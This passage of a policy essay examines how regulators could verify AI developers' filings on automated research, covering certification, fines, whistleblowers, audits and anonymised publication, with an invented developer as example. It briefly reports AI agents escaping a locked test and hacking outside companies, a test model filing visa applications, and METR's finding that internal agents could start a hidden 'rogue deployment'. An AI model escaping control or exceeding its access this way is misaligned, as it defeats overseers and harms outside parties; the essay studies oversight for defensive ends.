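A regulator could fix this by requiring companies to keep a small set of records. To support its 12% figure, Merrow needs one line per code change, recording who or what wrote the change, who opened it and for how long. That is 400,000 short lines a quarter, which would fit on a phone. Merrow should also keep the script that did the counting, because many honest errors would be in it.

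### A named officer who signs

ARI's plan would require each developer to name an officer responsible for its safety framework, but it wouldn't require anyone to sign the quarterly filings. Under the FRONTIER Act, outside auditors would certify their own reports, but no company executive would certify the summaries.

Listed companies have been under a stricter rule since Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must sign each quarterly and annual report and certify that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no material untruth or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also certify that they are responsible for the internal controls behind the figures, have recently evaluated them, and have told the auditors about any serious weakness.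 An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or 20 if the act was wilful.

Researchers disagree about how much an executive's signature achieves. In 2002 the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), found that share prices barely reacted to who had signed. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, found that banks' shares rose, especially at banks whose business was hard for outsiders to assess. AI developers are also hard for outsiders to assess, so their signatures may matter more than an ordinary manufacturer's. But both studies measure whether investors believed the signatures, and investors could be wrong.

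Cohen, Dey and Lys studied company accounts in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008). After the Act, companies relied less on accounting judgements to improve their profits and more on real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The scandals and the Act's other provisions came at the same time, so we can't attribute the change to signatures alone. Still, AI regulators should expect something similar, because an executive who won't sign a false review rate may let staff raise the real rate by making trivial code changes.

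Prosecutors tested the criminal provision in a case against executives of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Several former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against Richard Scrushy, the chief executive. His lawyers argued that they had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Having to sign seems to have affected Weston Smith more. He was one of the finance chiefs, and he went to the authorities after signing false certifications.

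For AI filings, the head of research should sign as well as the chief executive. That person knows whether a reported figure like 12% is plausible and can't easily claim that someone else hid the truth. The promise about controls would be the most useful part of the certificate, because somebody would have to test the counting script before the executives signed. The certificate would be a formality if the person signing it were a lawyer who couldn't explain how the company counted reviews.

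### What the fines deter

| Law | Maximum fine | Main triggers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Failing to publish or send a required document or to report an incident; a materially false statement about catastrophic risk; breaking the company's own safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Missing reports; false statements |
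| Illinois's SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Separate caps for first and repeat violations, as in New York | Breaking the duties to publish and report, and from 2028 to hire an auditor |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaking the Act's rules; incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information; refusing access to a model |
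| FRONTIER Act (bill), reporting duties | $1 million per violation per day | Failing to report, publish or undergo an audit; a knowingly false statement in the public report on a new model |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), emergency orders | $10 million per violation per day, and up to 10 years in prison | Disobeying an order that restricts a model; prison only if wilful |

The EU has the broadest grounds for penalties. The European Commission can fine a developer for a false or incomplete answer, whether the developer was dishonest or careless, so it could punish some selective framing.

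American bans on false statements have gaps that affect filings on automated research. California's law bans any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, and an invented figure for research agents' computing power might not count as one. The FRONTIER Act's ban covers only the public report on each new model, so it would not apply to a lie in a confidential quarterly summary. An older federal law fills most of that gap. It sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency. Congress could close the rest by adding the quarterly summaries to the FRONTIER Act's ban.

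The usual way to estimate whether a fine deters is:

expected penalty = chance of detection × fine

For a company earning $50 billion a year, a $1 million fine equals about ten minutes of revenue. The chance of detection is harder to estimate. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied the closer scrutiny that Arthur Andersen's clients faced after the firm collapsed, and concluded that only about a third of frauds at listed companies are detected in normal times. If false filings were detected at the same rate, the expected penalty for one would be about $333,000, or three and a half minutes of revenue.

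A third is probably too high for AI filings, because listed companies have auditors and many sceptical investors. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California's law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Whether $333,000 deters anyone depends on what a lie is worth. Suppose an honest filing would lead officials to make Merrow pause its research agents for two weeks, at a cost of $100 million. To make lying a bad bet, the fine would have to be at least:

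gain ÷ chance of detection = $100 million ÷ 1/3 = $300 million

That is 300 times California's maximum. An early version of California's bill had a limit of $10 million, according to the state's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which is less than two hours' revenue for Merrow if it earned $50 billion a year. Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine could reach $300 million if the false statement stood for 300 days and a court agreed that the violation continues until someone corrects it. The EU's 3% fine would be $1.5 billion at the same revenue, enough to deter this lie even if the chance of detection were 7%.

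This calculation leaves out that most managers don't lie whenever it's profitable, and that a company caught lying would also face investigators, lawsuits and resignations. But a $1 million fine can't do much by itself to deter false reports, and officials shouldn't assume a filing is true because there is a penalty for false ones.

### Revenue, prison and reputation

A fine set as a percentage of sales grows with the company, unlike a fixed sum written into law, but it works badly for a developer with large spending and few sales. Three per cent of that developer's sales would be very little, so the EU's €15 million minimum would apply, which is small for a start-up that spends billions on computing. A percentage of spending on AI development would suit these companies better, and the FRONTIER Act already defines that spending to decide which developers it covers.

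Prison threatens executives more directly than a fine, which the company can pay for them. Prison should apply only to people who knew that a statement was false. If executives feared prison for errors, they would have lawyers draft every filing, and the lawyers would remove useful information.

Companies can lose far more from a damaged reputation than from legal penalties. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin examined 585 companies that the SEC had pursued for false accounts. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the loss from damaged reputation was more than seven times as large. But Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), found almost no reputational loss when companies broke pollution rules. Investors who have been lied to demand better terms afterwards, but the people harmed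 by a factory's pollution are rarely its customers.

A false filing about human review seems closer to the pollution cases. The people at risk are mostly strangers to the company, and its customers may not care whether a human reviewed the code. Confidentiality weakens the reputational penalty further, because people can't avoid a company over a lie they never hear about. A reporting law should therefore require the receiving body to publish any finding that a developer knowingly filed a false report, even if the report itself stays secret.

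### Letting companies correct themselves

ARI's plan would penalize a developer for knowingly false statements and missing records, but not for errors it found and corrected in good faith, or merely for truthfully disclosing bad news.

Companies need protection when they correct their own reports, because otherwise they can save money by staying quiet. Suppose Merrow discovers that the 12% it reported should have been 9%, and the law fines any inaccurate figure $1 million. If it reports the error, it pays $1 million. If it stays quiet, it has a one-in-three chance of being fined, so it pays $333,000 on average. A higher fine widens the gap. With ARI's protection, Merrow would pay nothing for reporting the error, so that would be the cheaper choice at any level of fine.

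The good-faith exceptions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act excuse a statement that was reasonable when the company made it, but they give the company no reason to check later whether it was accurate.

A company could abuse the protection for corrected errors by reporting a figure it knows is too favorable, waiting until officials have made their decision, and then claiming to have just found the mistake. Under American tax law, taxpayers can avoid a penalty for carelessness by amending a return, but only if the original was not fraudulent and they amend it before the tax authority contacts them about it. An AI rule could set the same limits and also require companies to correct an error within 30 days of discovering it.

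Examiners could also learn from the pattern of corrections. If none of the 168 items that six developers would file each year were ever corrected, probably nobody was rechecking them. If one company's corrections always came late and always made it look worse, examiners should look more closely at its original figures.

### Employees who speak up

Employees are most likely to know what a filing leaves out. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Of the employees the researchers could identify, 82% were fired, quit under pressure or lost much of their role.

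California's SB 53 protects staff who report a serious danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the act, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel inside the company. This protection covers only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical incidents, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a crime or other breach of law. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue under SB 53, but the remedies do little for someone whose career in a small industry has ended, because they are limited to court orders and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

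The June discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives was much stronger. It covered contractors and former staff, and protected reports to regulators, Congress or a supervisor. A whistleblower who won a case would get their job back, double their lost pay, and damages. No employment contract could waive these rights. This matters because until 2024 OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose vested shares for criticising the company. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, has no whistleblower section.

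Paying informants also helps. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, where the government often pays informants a share of what it recovers, and 14% in other industries. The SEC pays informants 10% to 30% of penalties, but only when the penalties exceed $1 million. On the same terms, an informant would receive nothing from a $1 million fine on a developer. Larger fines would therefore also make violations more likely to be detected.

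Automation will make whistleblowing less reliable. When hundreds of engineers review code, many of them know roughly how much review takes place. If agents do most of the work and a few people read a dashboard, fewer people will be able to notice that a filing is false. Outside checks will have to catch some of the false filings that employees would otherwise have noticed.

### Audits

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of AI developers. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*. The audits won't directly test the quarterly risk summaries. Like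 the White House accord's audits, they will cover research agents only if the company's own documents do.

The FRONTIER Act would add regular assessments for the largest companies, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An assessor licensed by the Commerce Department would examine their risk management, including for internal use, at least every six months, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time. The assessor would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would have to report any limits on that access. The White House signatories have promised to hire auditors by 31 December, but those auditors are not guaranteed the same access.

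Companies object that outsiders will see too much. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice, warning that the June draft's audits could put trade secrets and private records at risk. The FRONTIER Act addresses much of this concern for its annual compliance audits by letting a company restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to read documents on its premises.

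A more serious problem is that companies choose and pay their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment on this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

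ARI's plan has several of the same features. Government examiners would do all the work at first. If a private auditing market developed, developers would pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. In the final stage, the government would choose one of the two auditors for each kind of risk, whereas the FRONTIER Act leaves the choice to the company. The Act would also shield licensed assessors from most lawsuits, which ARI opposes wherever the public depends mainly on their work.

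The checks can be small. An examiner could pick 200 of Merrow's AI-written changes at random and count how many a person had opened. If the true rate were 12%, the examiner would find about 24. If it were 4%, the examiner would find about eight, and would almost never find 24 by chance. A sample of 200 would therefore catch a company that reported 12% when the true rate was 4%, though reliably telling 12% from 9% would take a sample of about 1,000.

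Examiners needn't check everything, either. If they tested two of the form's seven fields each quarter, chosen at random, the chance that they would test a figure that was false all year is:

1 − (5/7)^4 ≈ 74%

If each test exposed Merrow's $100 million lie, the fine needed to deter it would fall from $300 million to about $135 million. Improving detection is probably easier than persuading Congress to authorize enormous fines, and it also catches honest errors.

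### METR's assessment of four companies

The broadest outside check so far was voluntary. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how the companies used those models. The main finding, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy, says the assessment produced a private report for each company and a public report on the industry of more than 300 pages.

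METR could verify what the models were able to do by testing them. It could also compare four companies' accounts of the same subject, such as monitoring, and question one that looked odd. It was much less able to check how many agents a company ran or whether its documents were complete, since the companies supplied that information. An invited assessor can't search a company's servers for a model that nobody has mentioned. In an earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR dealt with this by asking for formal assurances about which models the report covered.

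That review also shows that questions can catch honest mistakes. Nobody had lied, so a fine would have achieved nothing, but METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication about whether its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor.

The four-company assessment had limited value to a government because officials could read the public report but had no right to see the private ones, which presumably had most of the detail about each company. Any of the companies could also have declined to take part. On 16 September ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations told Senate leaders that audits must be mandatory, because voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

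### Whether developers have a reason to mislead

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders will find reports on internal models hard to verify, and that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check. But they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published frameworks and reports create a written record that regulators can use against a company if its claims prove false or incomplete.

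They have a point about ordinary quarters, because Merrow gains little by reporting 12% when the truth is 9%, and it would have to keep the false figure consistent with its logs, its staff's accounts and every later filing. Companies have also volunteered embarrassing facts, as OpenAI did about the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic did about its models' visa applications.

A written record deters misleading reports only if someone eventually checks it against the facts. A company's published framework describes what the company intends to do, so regulators can't use it to tell whether a confidential figure is wrong. Selective framing is even harder to detect, because each sentence in the report is true.

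The incentive to mislead regulators also grows when accurate reports matter most. The operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant misled the NRC despite a written record, because an honest answer could have meant an early shutdown. An AI developer would face the same temptation when an accurate figure could lead officials to restrict its best internal model, or when admitting to weak oversight could make it lose its lead over a rival.

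A regulator can therefore accept most routine figures with light sampling and save full examinations for the filings that decisions depend on. ARI would allow an examination whenever a filing, an incident or a whistleblower gave cause for one. The rule should also require one before officials rely on a company's own figure to let a disputed activity continue. At Davis-Besse, this would have required an inspector to look at the reactor lid.

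## Releasing reported data late, in aggregate or without names

An examiner can check a company's confidential figures without making them public. A government can still publish part of what companies file. It can wait until the details have lost their commercial value, combine companies' figures, leave out names, or give ranges instead of exact numbers.

Merrow, the invented developer, reported that people read 12% of its 368,000 AI-written code changes in one quarter. Suppose four other developers each had 100,000 AI-written changes and their staff read half of them.

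| Method | What the public would learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Six months later, that people at Merrow read 12% | The current rate |
| Total | People at the five developers read 32% | Which developer reads least |
| No names | People at one developer read 12%, and at four others 50% | Which developer has the low rate |
| Range | People at Merrow read between 10% and 20% | Small changes from quarter to quarter |

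The 32% figure is accurate, since people read 244,160 of the 768,000 changes. But nearly half of the changes came from Merrow, and nobody could work out Merrow's own rate from the total. Totals can show whether the whole industry is automating faster, but they are little help in finding a careless company. Officials would have each company's filing and could question Merrow, though voters couldn't tell whether they had done so.

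Ranges let readers compare named companies, provided the regulator fixes the bands in advance. For computing power, each band could end at twice the figure it starts at, say 100 to 200 units, then 200 to 400. A company whose use doubled every 3.6 months would move up a band a little less than once a quarter, so readers would see rapid growth without learning the exact amount.

### Plans for industry totals

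Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect their four candidate measures confidentially, "potentially in the form of industry-wide aggregates". The two measures they rate as highly sensitive are how a company divides its computing power and how far it relies on AI in high-stakes decisions. Industry totals work well for computing power because it is a quantity. Survey answers about decisions are harder to add up, but a regulator could count the large training runs in a year that began with an AI recommendation that managers adopted almost unchanged.

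The proposal does not specify who would add up the figures. If a trade body combined them and sent the government only the totals, officials would know no more about Merrow than the public did. The receiving body should get the separate figures and add them up itself.

Under ARI's plan, the government would publish an annual aggregate report on automated research, alongside the public summaries on safety and oversight. Since companies would file every quarter, the regulator could also publish totals every quarter with little extra work.

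Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has some experience of publishing this way. It tested more than 30 models over two years and mostly kept the results within government and the companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives mainly combined results. In late 2023, for example, the best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%. AISI wrote that it wanted to illustrate trends, not compare specific models or developers. One drawback is that readers of the summary learn that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's protections as another's, but not which models these were.

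AISI could safely combine its results because it ran the tests itself, but totals from companies' own filings are much less informative if each company counts differently.

Totals can also miss the most important change. Chan and colleagues point out that automating the last human task, such as setting the research direction, could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the figures. If one company did this first, an industry total would change even less.

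### Adding up figures from very few companies

A published total can reveal a single company's figure. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter for statistical agencies, gives the example of a region with one mining company. The published turnover for mining in that region is the company's own turnover, and a nearby competitor will know whose it is. If there are two mining companies, each can subtract its own turnover from the total to find the other's. Agencies therefore usually require at least three contributors to any total.

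Three may not be enough if one company is much larger than the rest. Many agencies also use the p-percent rule. They withhold a total if what remains after removing the two largest contributions is less than p% of the largest:

withhold if total − largest − second largest < (p ÷ 100) × largest

Suppose that p is 15 and that the contributions are the computing power used by each developer's research agents.

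| Contributions | Total | Left after removing the two largest | 15% of the largest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 10, 6 and 4 | 100 | 20 | 7.5 | Publish |
| 60, 35 and 5 | 100 | 5 | 9 | Withhold |

The rule guards against the company with the second-largest figure because that company can best estimate the largest. In the three-company case, the company with 35 subtracts its own figure from 100 and learns that the leader used at most 65, which is only about 8% above the true 60. In the five-company case, the company with 30 gets an upper limit of 70, which is 40% above the true figure. The agency sets p to the smallest percentage error it is willing to leave in a rival's estimate.

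A total that passes the test can become unsafe if companies publish their own figures. If the developers with 50 and 10 do so, anyone can subtract 60 from the total, leaving 40 for the developers with 30, 6 and 4. The developer with 6 can then subtract its own figure and estimate 34 for the developer with 30, which is 13% too high and so within the 15% limit. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish some figures voluntarily, so a regulator would have to rerun the test whenever a company released a number. Some companies also start with inside knowledge, such as Google, which builds its own models and sells computing power to Anthropic.

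Statisticians keep p secret. If the company with 30 knew that p was 15, it could infer from the published total that the smaller companies used at least 15% as much as the leader. The leader and the smaller companies together used 70, so the leader used at most 70 ÷ 1.15, or about 61. The company's estimate would then be 22% too high instead of 40%. But outsiders who don't know p can't tell whether the regulator is withholding too much, so an inspector general should check.

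Hiding one number is often not enough, because readers can work it out from others. If a table showed 500 units of computing power in total, with 200 for training and 220 for customers, readers could subtract to find that research agents used the remaining 80. The regulator would have to hide a second entry. Growth rates can also reveal a hidden number. If the regulator withheld last quarter's total and then announced that this quarter's 100 was a 25% increase, readers could work out that last quarter's was 80. *Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994), a guide for US federal statisticians, tells agencies to withhold a change if they withheld either of the figures behind it. For a weighted average, agencies apply the disclosure test to the weights. The 32% review rate would pass, because its weights are the numbers of AI-written changes, and the three smallest developers' 300,000 is far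 more than 15% of Merrow's 368,000.

Under the p-percent rule, a regulator could have to stop publishing a figure on automated research because one company was pulling far ahead, which is when the public would most want to see it. Suppose the leader with 50 doubled its use every 3.6 months while the other four companies' use stayed the same. After about five months the leader would pass 133, the remaining 20 would be less than 15% of that, and the regulator would have to stop publishing the figure.

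The regulator could at least announce that it had withheld the total because one or two companies dominated it. It could also ask the exposed companies for permission to publish. American agricultural statisticians do this for some estimates, but every party at risk must agree, and any can later withdraw. Otherwise the regulator could publish a range. Ignoring the rule would be a mistake because, according to sdcTools, a company that sees its figure exposed in a published table may refuse to answer the next survey or answer it inaccurately.

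### Incidents without names

California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual report from 1 January 2027 with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report goes to the legislature and the governor. The state's official listing, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives the same date for the first report and shows none filed so far.

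The report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. It covers only incidents. Companies also send the office summaries of risk from internal use, but the law doesn't require any public account of these, even in aggregate. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that readers won't learn which AI models were involved in an incident.

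Removing names protects a company only if readers can't recognise the event. If an anonymous report described about 1,200 agents escaping a locked test and hacking into two other companies, anyone who followed the news in July 2026 would know the developer was OpenAI. The 20 visa applications from Anthropic's test model would be just as easy to recognise. To disguise the OpenAI event, officials would have to write something like "agents gained unauthorised access to outside systems", which would also describe an agent that opened one file by mistake.

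Less famous incidents are also hard to disguise among half a dozen developers. If journalists asked all six about an anonymous escape and five truthfully denied it, everyone would know it happened at the sixth. NASA collects confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers and removes identifying details before publishing them. Anonymity works there because NASA receives tens of thousands of reports a year from people at many airlines.

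Hiding a company's name does little good once the company has described the incident itself. A better law would require the regulator to name the developer in any incident that is already public and keep anonymity for near misses that no outsider noticed. The regulator's descriptions of near misses could focus on the broken safeguard, which is what other developers need to know. For example, the regulator could write that an agent had used a test account's forgotten password, without giving the date or the task.

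California's office could still make its report useful within the law. Companies must give the date of each incident and say whether it involved internal use, so the office could publish how many incidents involved internal models and the typical number of days between an incident and the company's report. But the state counts few events that cause no injury or damage, so the first report may contain few or no incidents even if an agent has escaped.

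### How long to wait

The Federal Reserve publishes the names of banks that borrow from its emergency lending facility, the discount window, about two years after each loan. Publishing a name immediately could start a run on the bank, but after two years the bank has usually recovered or failed. Secrets about AI models lose their value sooner. AISI, using outside data, estimated that openly available models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. So a rival would gain little in November from learning how capable Merrow's best model had been in March.

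That estimate compares released models, so it may understate how long a company can keep a lead with a model it uses only internally. Unannounced training runs and unfixed weaknesses stay sensitive however old the filing is, but a six-month delay seems a reasonable starting point for most other figures.

Six months is a long time for anyone who needs to act on the data. If the government had published an annual report on 2025 the following March, people would still have been reading it in August, even though its figures predated the steep rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research. Chan and colleagues add that many of their measures are lagging indicators, which record automation that has already happened. By the time these measures show a worrying trend, there may be much less time to respond, and a publication delay leaves even less.

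Data released late is still useful, because officials would have the current filings and other readers can use older data. Economists estimating whether automated research will speed up or fade need several years of spending figures, so waiting six more months for the latest ones hardly matters. Voters can use late data to judge whether officials responded to what they knew.

A regulator might want to publish industry totals promptly and each company's figures six months later. For computing power, rivals could combine the two releases to estimate what a company has now. Suppose the late figures show that one developer had half of the industry's computing power for research agents in March, and the latest total, for September, is 100 units. A rival could guess that the developer now has about 50, and would be close unless the companies' shares had shifted a lot. The regulator would have to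 check how accurate such guesses would be before each release. If they would be too accurate, it could publish the total promptly and give the late company figures as ranges. It could still publish exact human-review rates, which are less sensitive.

The law should set the delay, however long it is. If publication depends on an official's decision each time, the official can postpone it whenever the figures are embarrassing. The FDA's recent attempt to open its files shows how unstable a discretionary policy can be.

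### The FDA's rejection letters

When the FDA decides it can't approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter, which explains the problems and often suggests how to fix them. The agency long treated these letters as confidential. In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing them, but the agency didn't act on it, and companies decided for themselves what to tell investors and patients.

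In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters in which the agency declined to approve a drug with the companies' press releases. The releases reflected only 93 of the agency's 687 reasons, or about 14%, according to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*. In 11 cases the company issued no press release, BioPharma Dive reported. An AI developer that chose what to publish from its own filing would also be tempted to leave things out, and nobody could use an industry total to correct its account.

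In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters from 2020 to 2024. The release changed less than the announcement suggested. *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that all the letters concerned drugs the agency later approved and that most were already public. FDA Law Blog's *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (2025) suggested that the real difference might be timing and ease of access. Readers previously had to look up each drug separately, and a single database makes the letters much easier to compare.

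The FDA made a larger change in September 2025, when it released 89 previously unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency, Act II*, noted that the public had never before had access to letters about drugs the agency hadn't approved. The FDA removed trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, but kept the companies' names.

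Industry lawyers objected to both the policy and how the FDA carried it out. Mondaq's *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law and Tradition* quotes an FDA regulation promising that the agency won't disclose even the existence of an application before approval. It also reports inconsistent redactions that left some companies' confidential information visible. According to RAPS's *Expert: FDA's real-time release of CRLs may violate law*, the lawyer Eva Temkin argued in June 2026 that publication broke the FDA's own regulations and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make and change rules. The article's headline also warns that publication may hinder discussion between the agency and companies. The fairness concern is serious, because companies had applied under a written promise of secrecy.

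In April 2026 a law firm petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drugmaker, asking it to warn companies before publishing their letters, and the agency paused its releases. It formally confirmed the pause in July and resumed days later. In October it issued a roadmap defending disclosure, *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (FDA, 2026). Less than six weeks later, Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the releases seemed to have stopped again. By then Marty Makary, the commissioner who had championed the policy, had left.

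Staff time was part of the problem. Scott Gottlieb, an earlier commissioner who decided against publishing the letters, later wrote that industry's objections had never been the issue and that the agency lacked the staff to redact the letters. An AI regulator could avoid much of this work by giving each field on its form a public part and a confidential part, both of which the company would fill in when it filed. With about 24 filings a year, checking them would take little time. The regulator could also give a company ten working days' notice to object to a specific passage, and publish on schedule unless the company showed what harm the passage would do. That would meet the petition's main request without letting companies stall.

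The FDA's policy is useful mainly because the letters contain the agency's own judgement of an application, so the public can see what officials objected to without reading the company's full submission. An AI regulator could similarly publish the letters in which it tells developers that their filings are inadequate, with sensitive details removed. If Merrow reported its 12% and the regulator replied that it needed the rate for training code, readers of the letter could see that someone had read the filing and asked the right question. Other developers would also learn what to include in their next filings.
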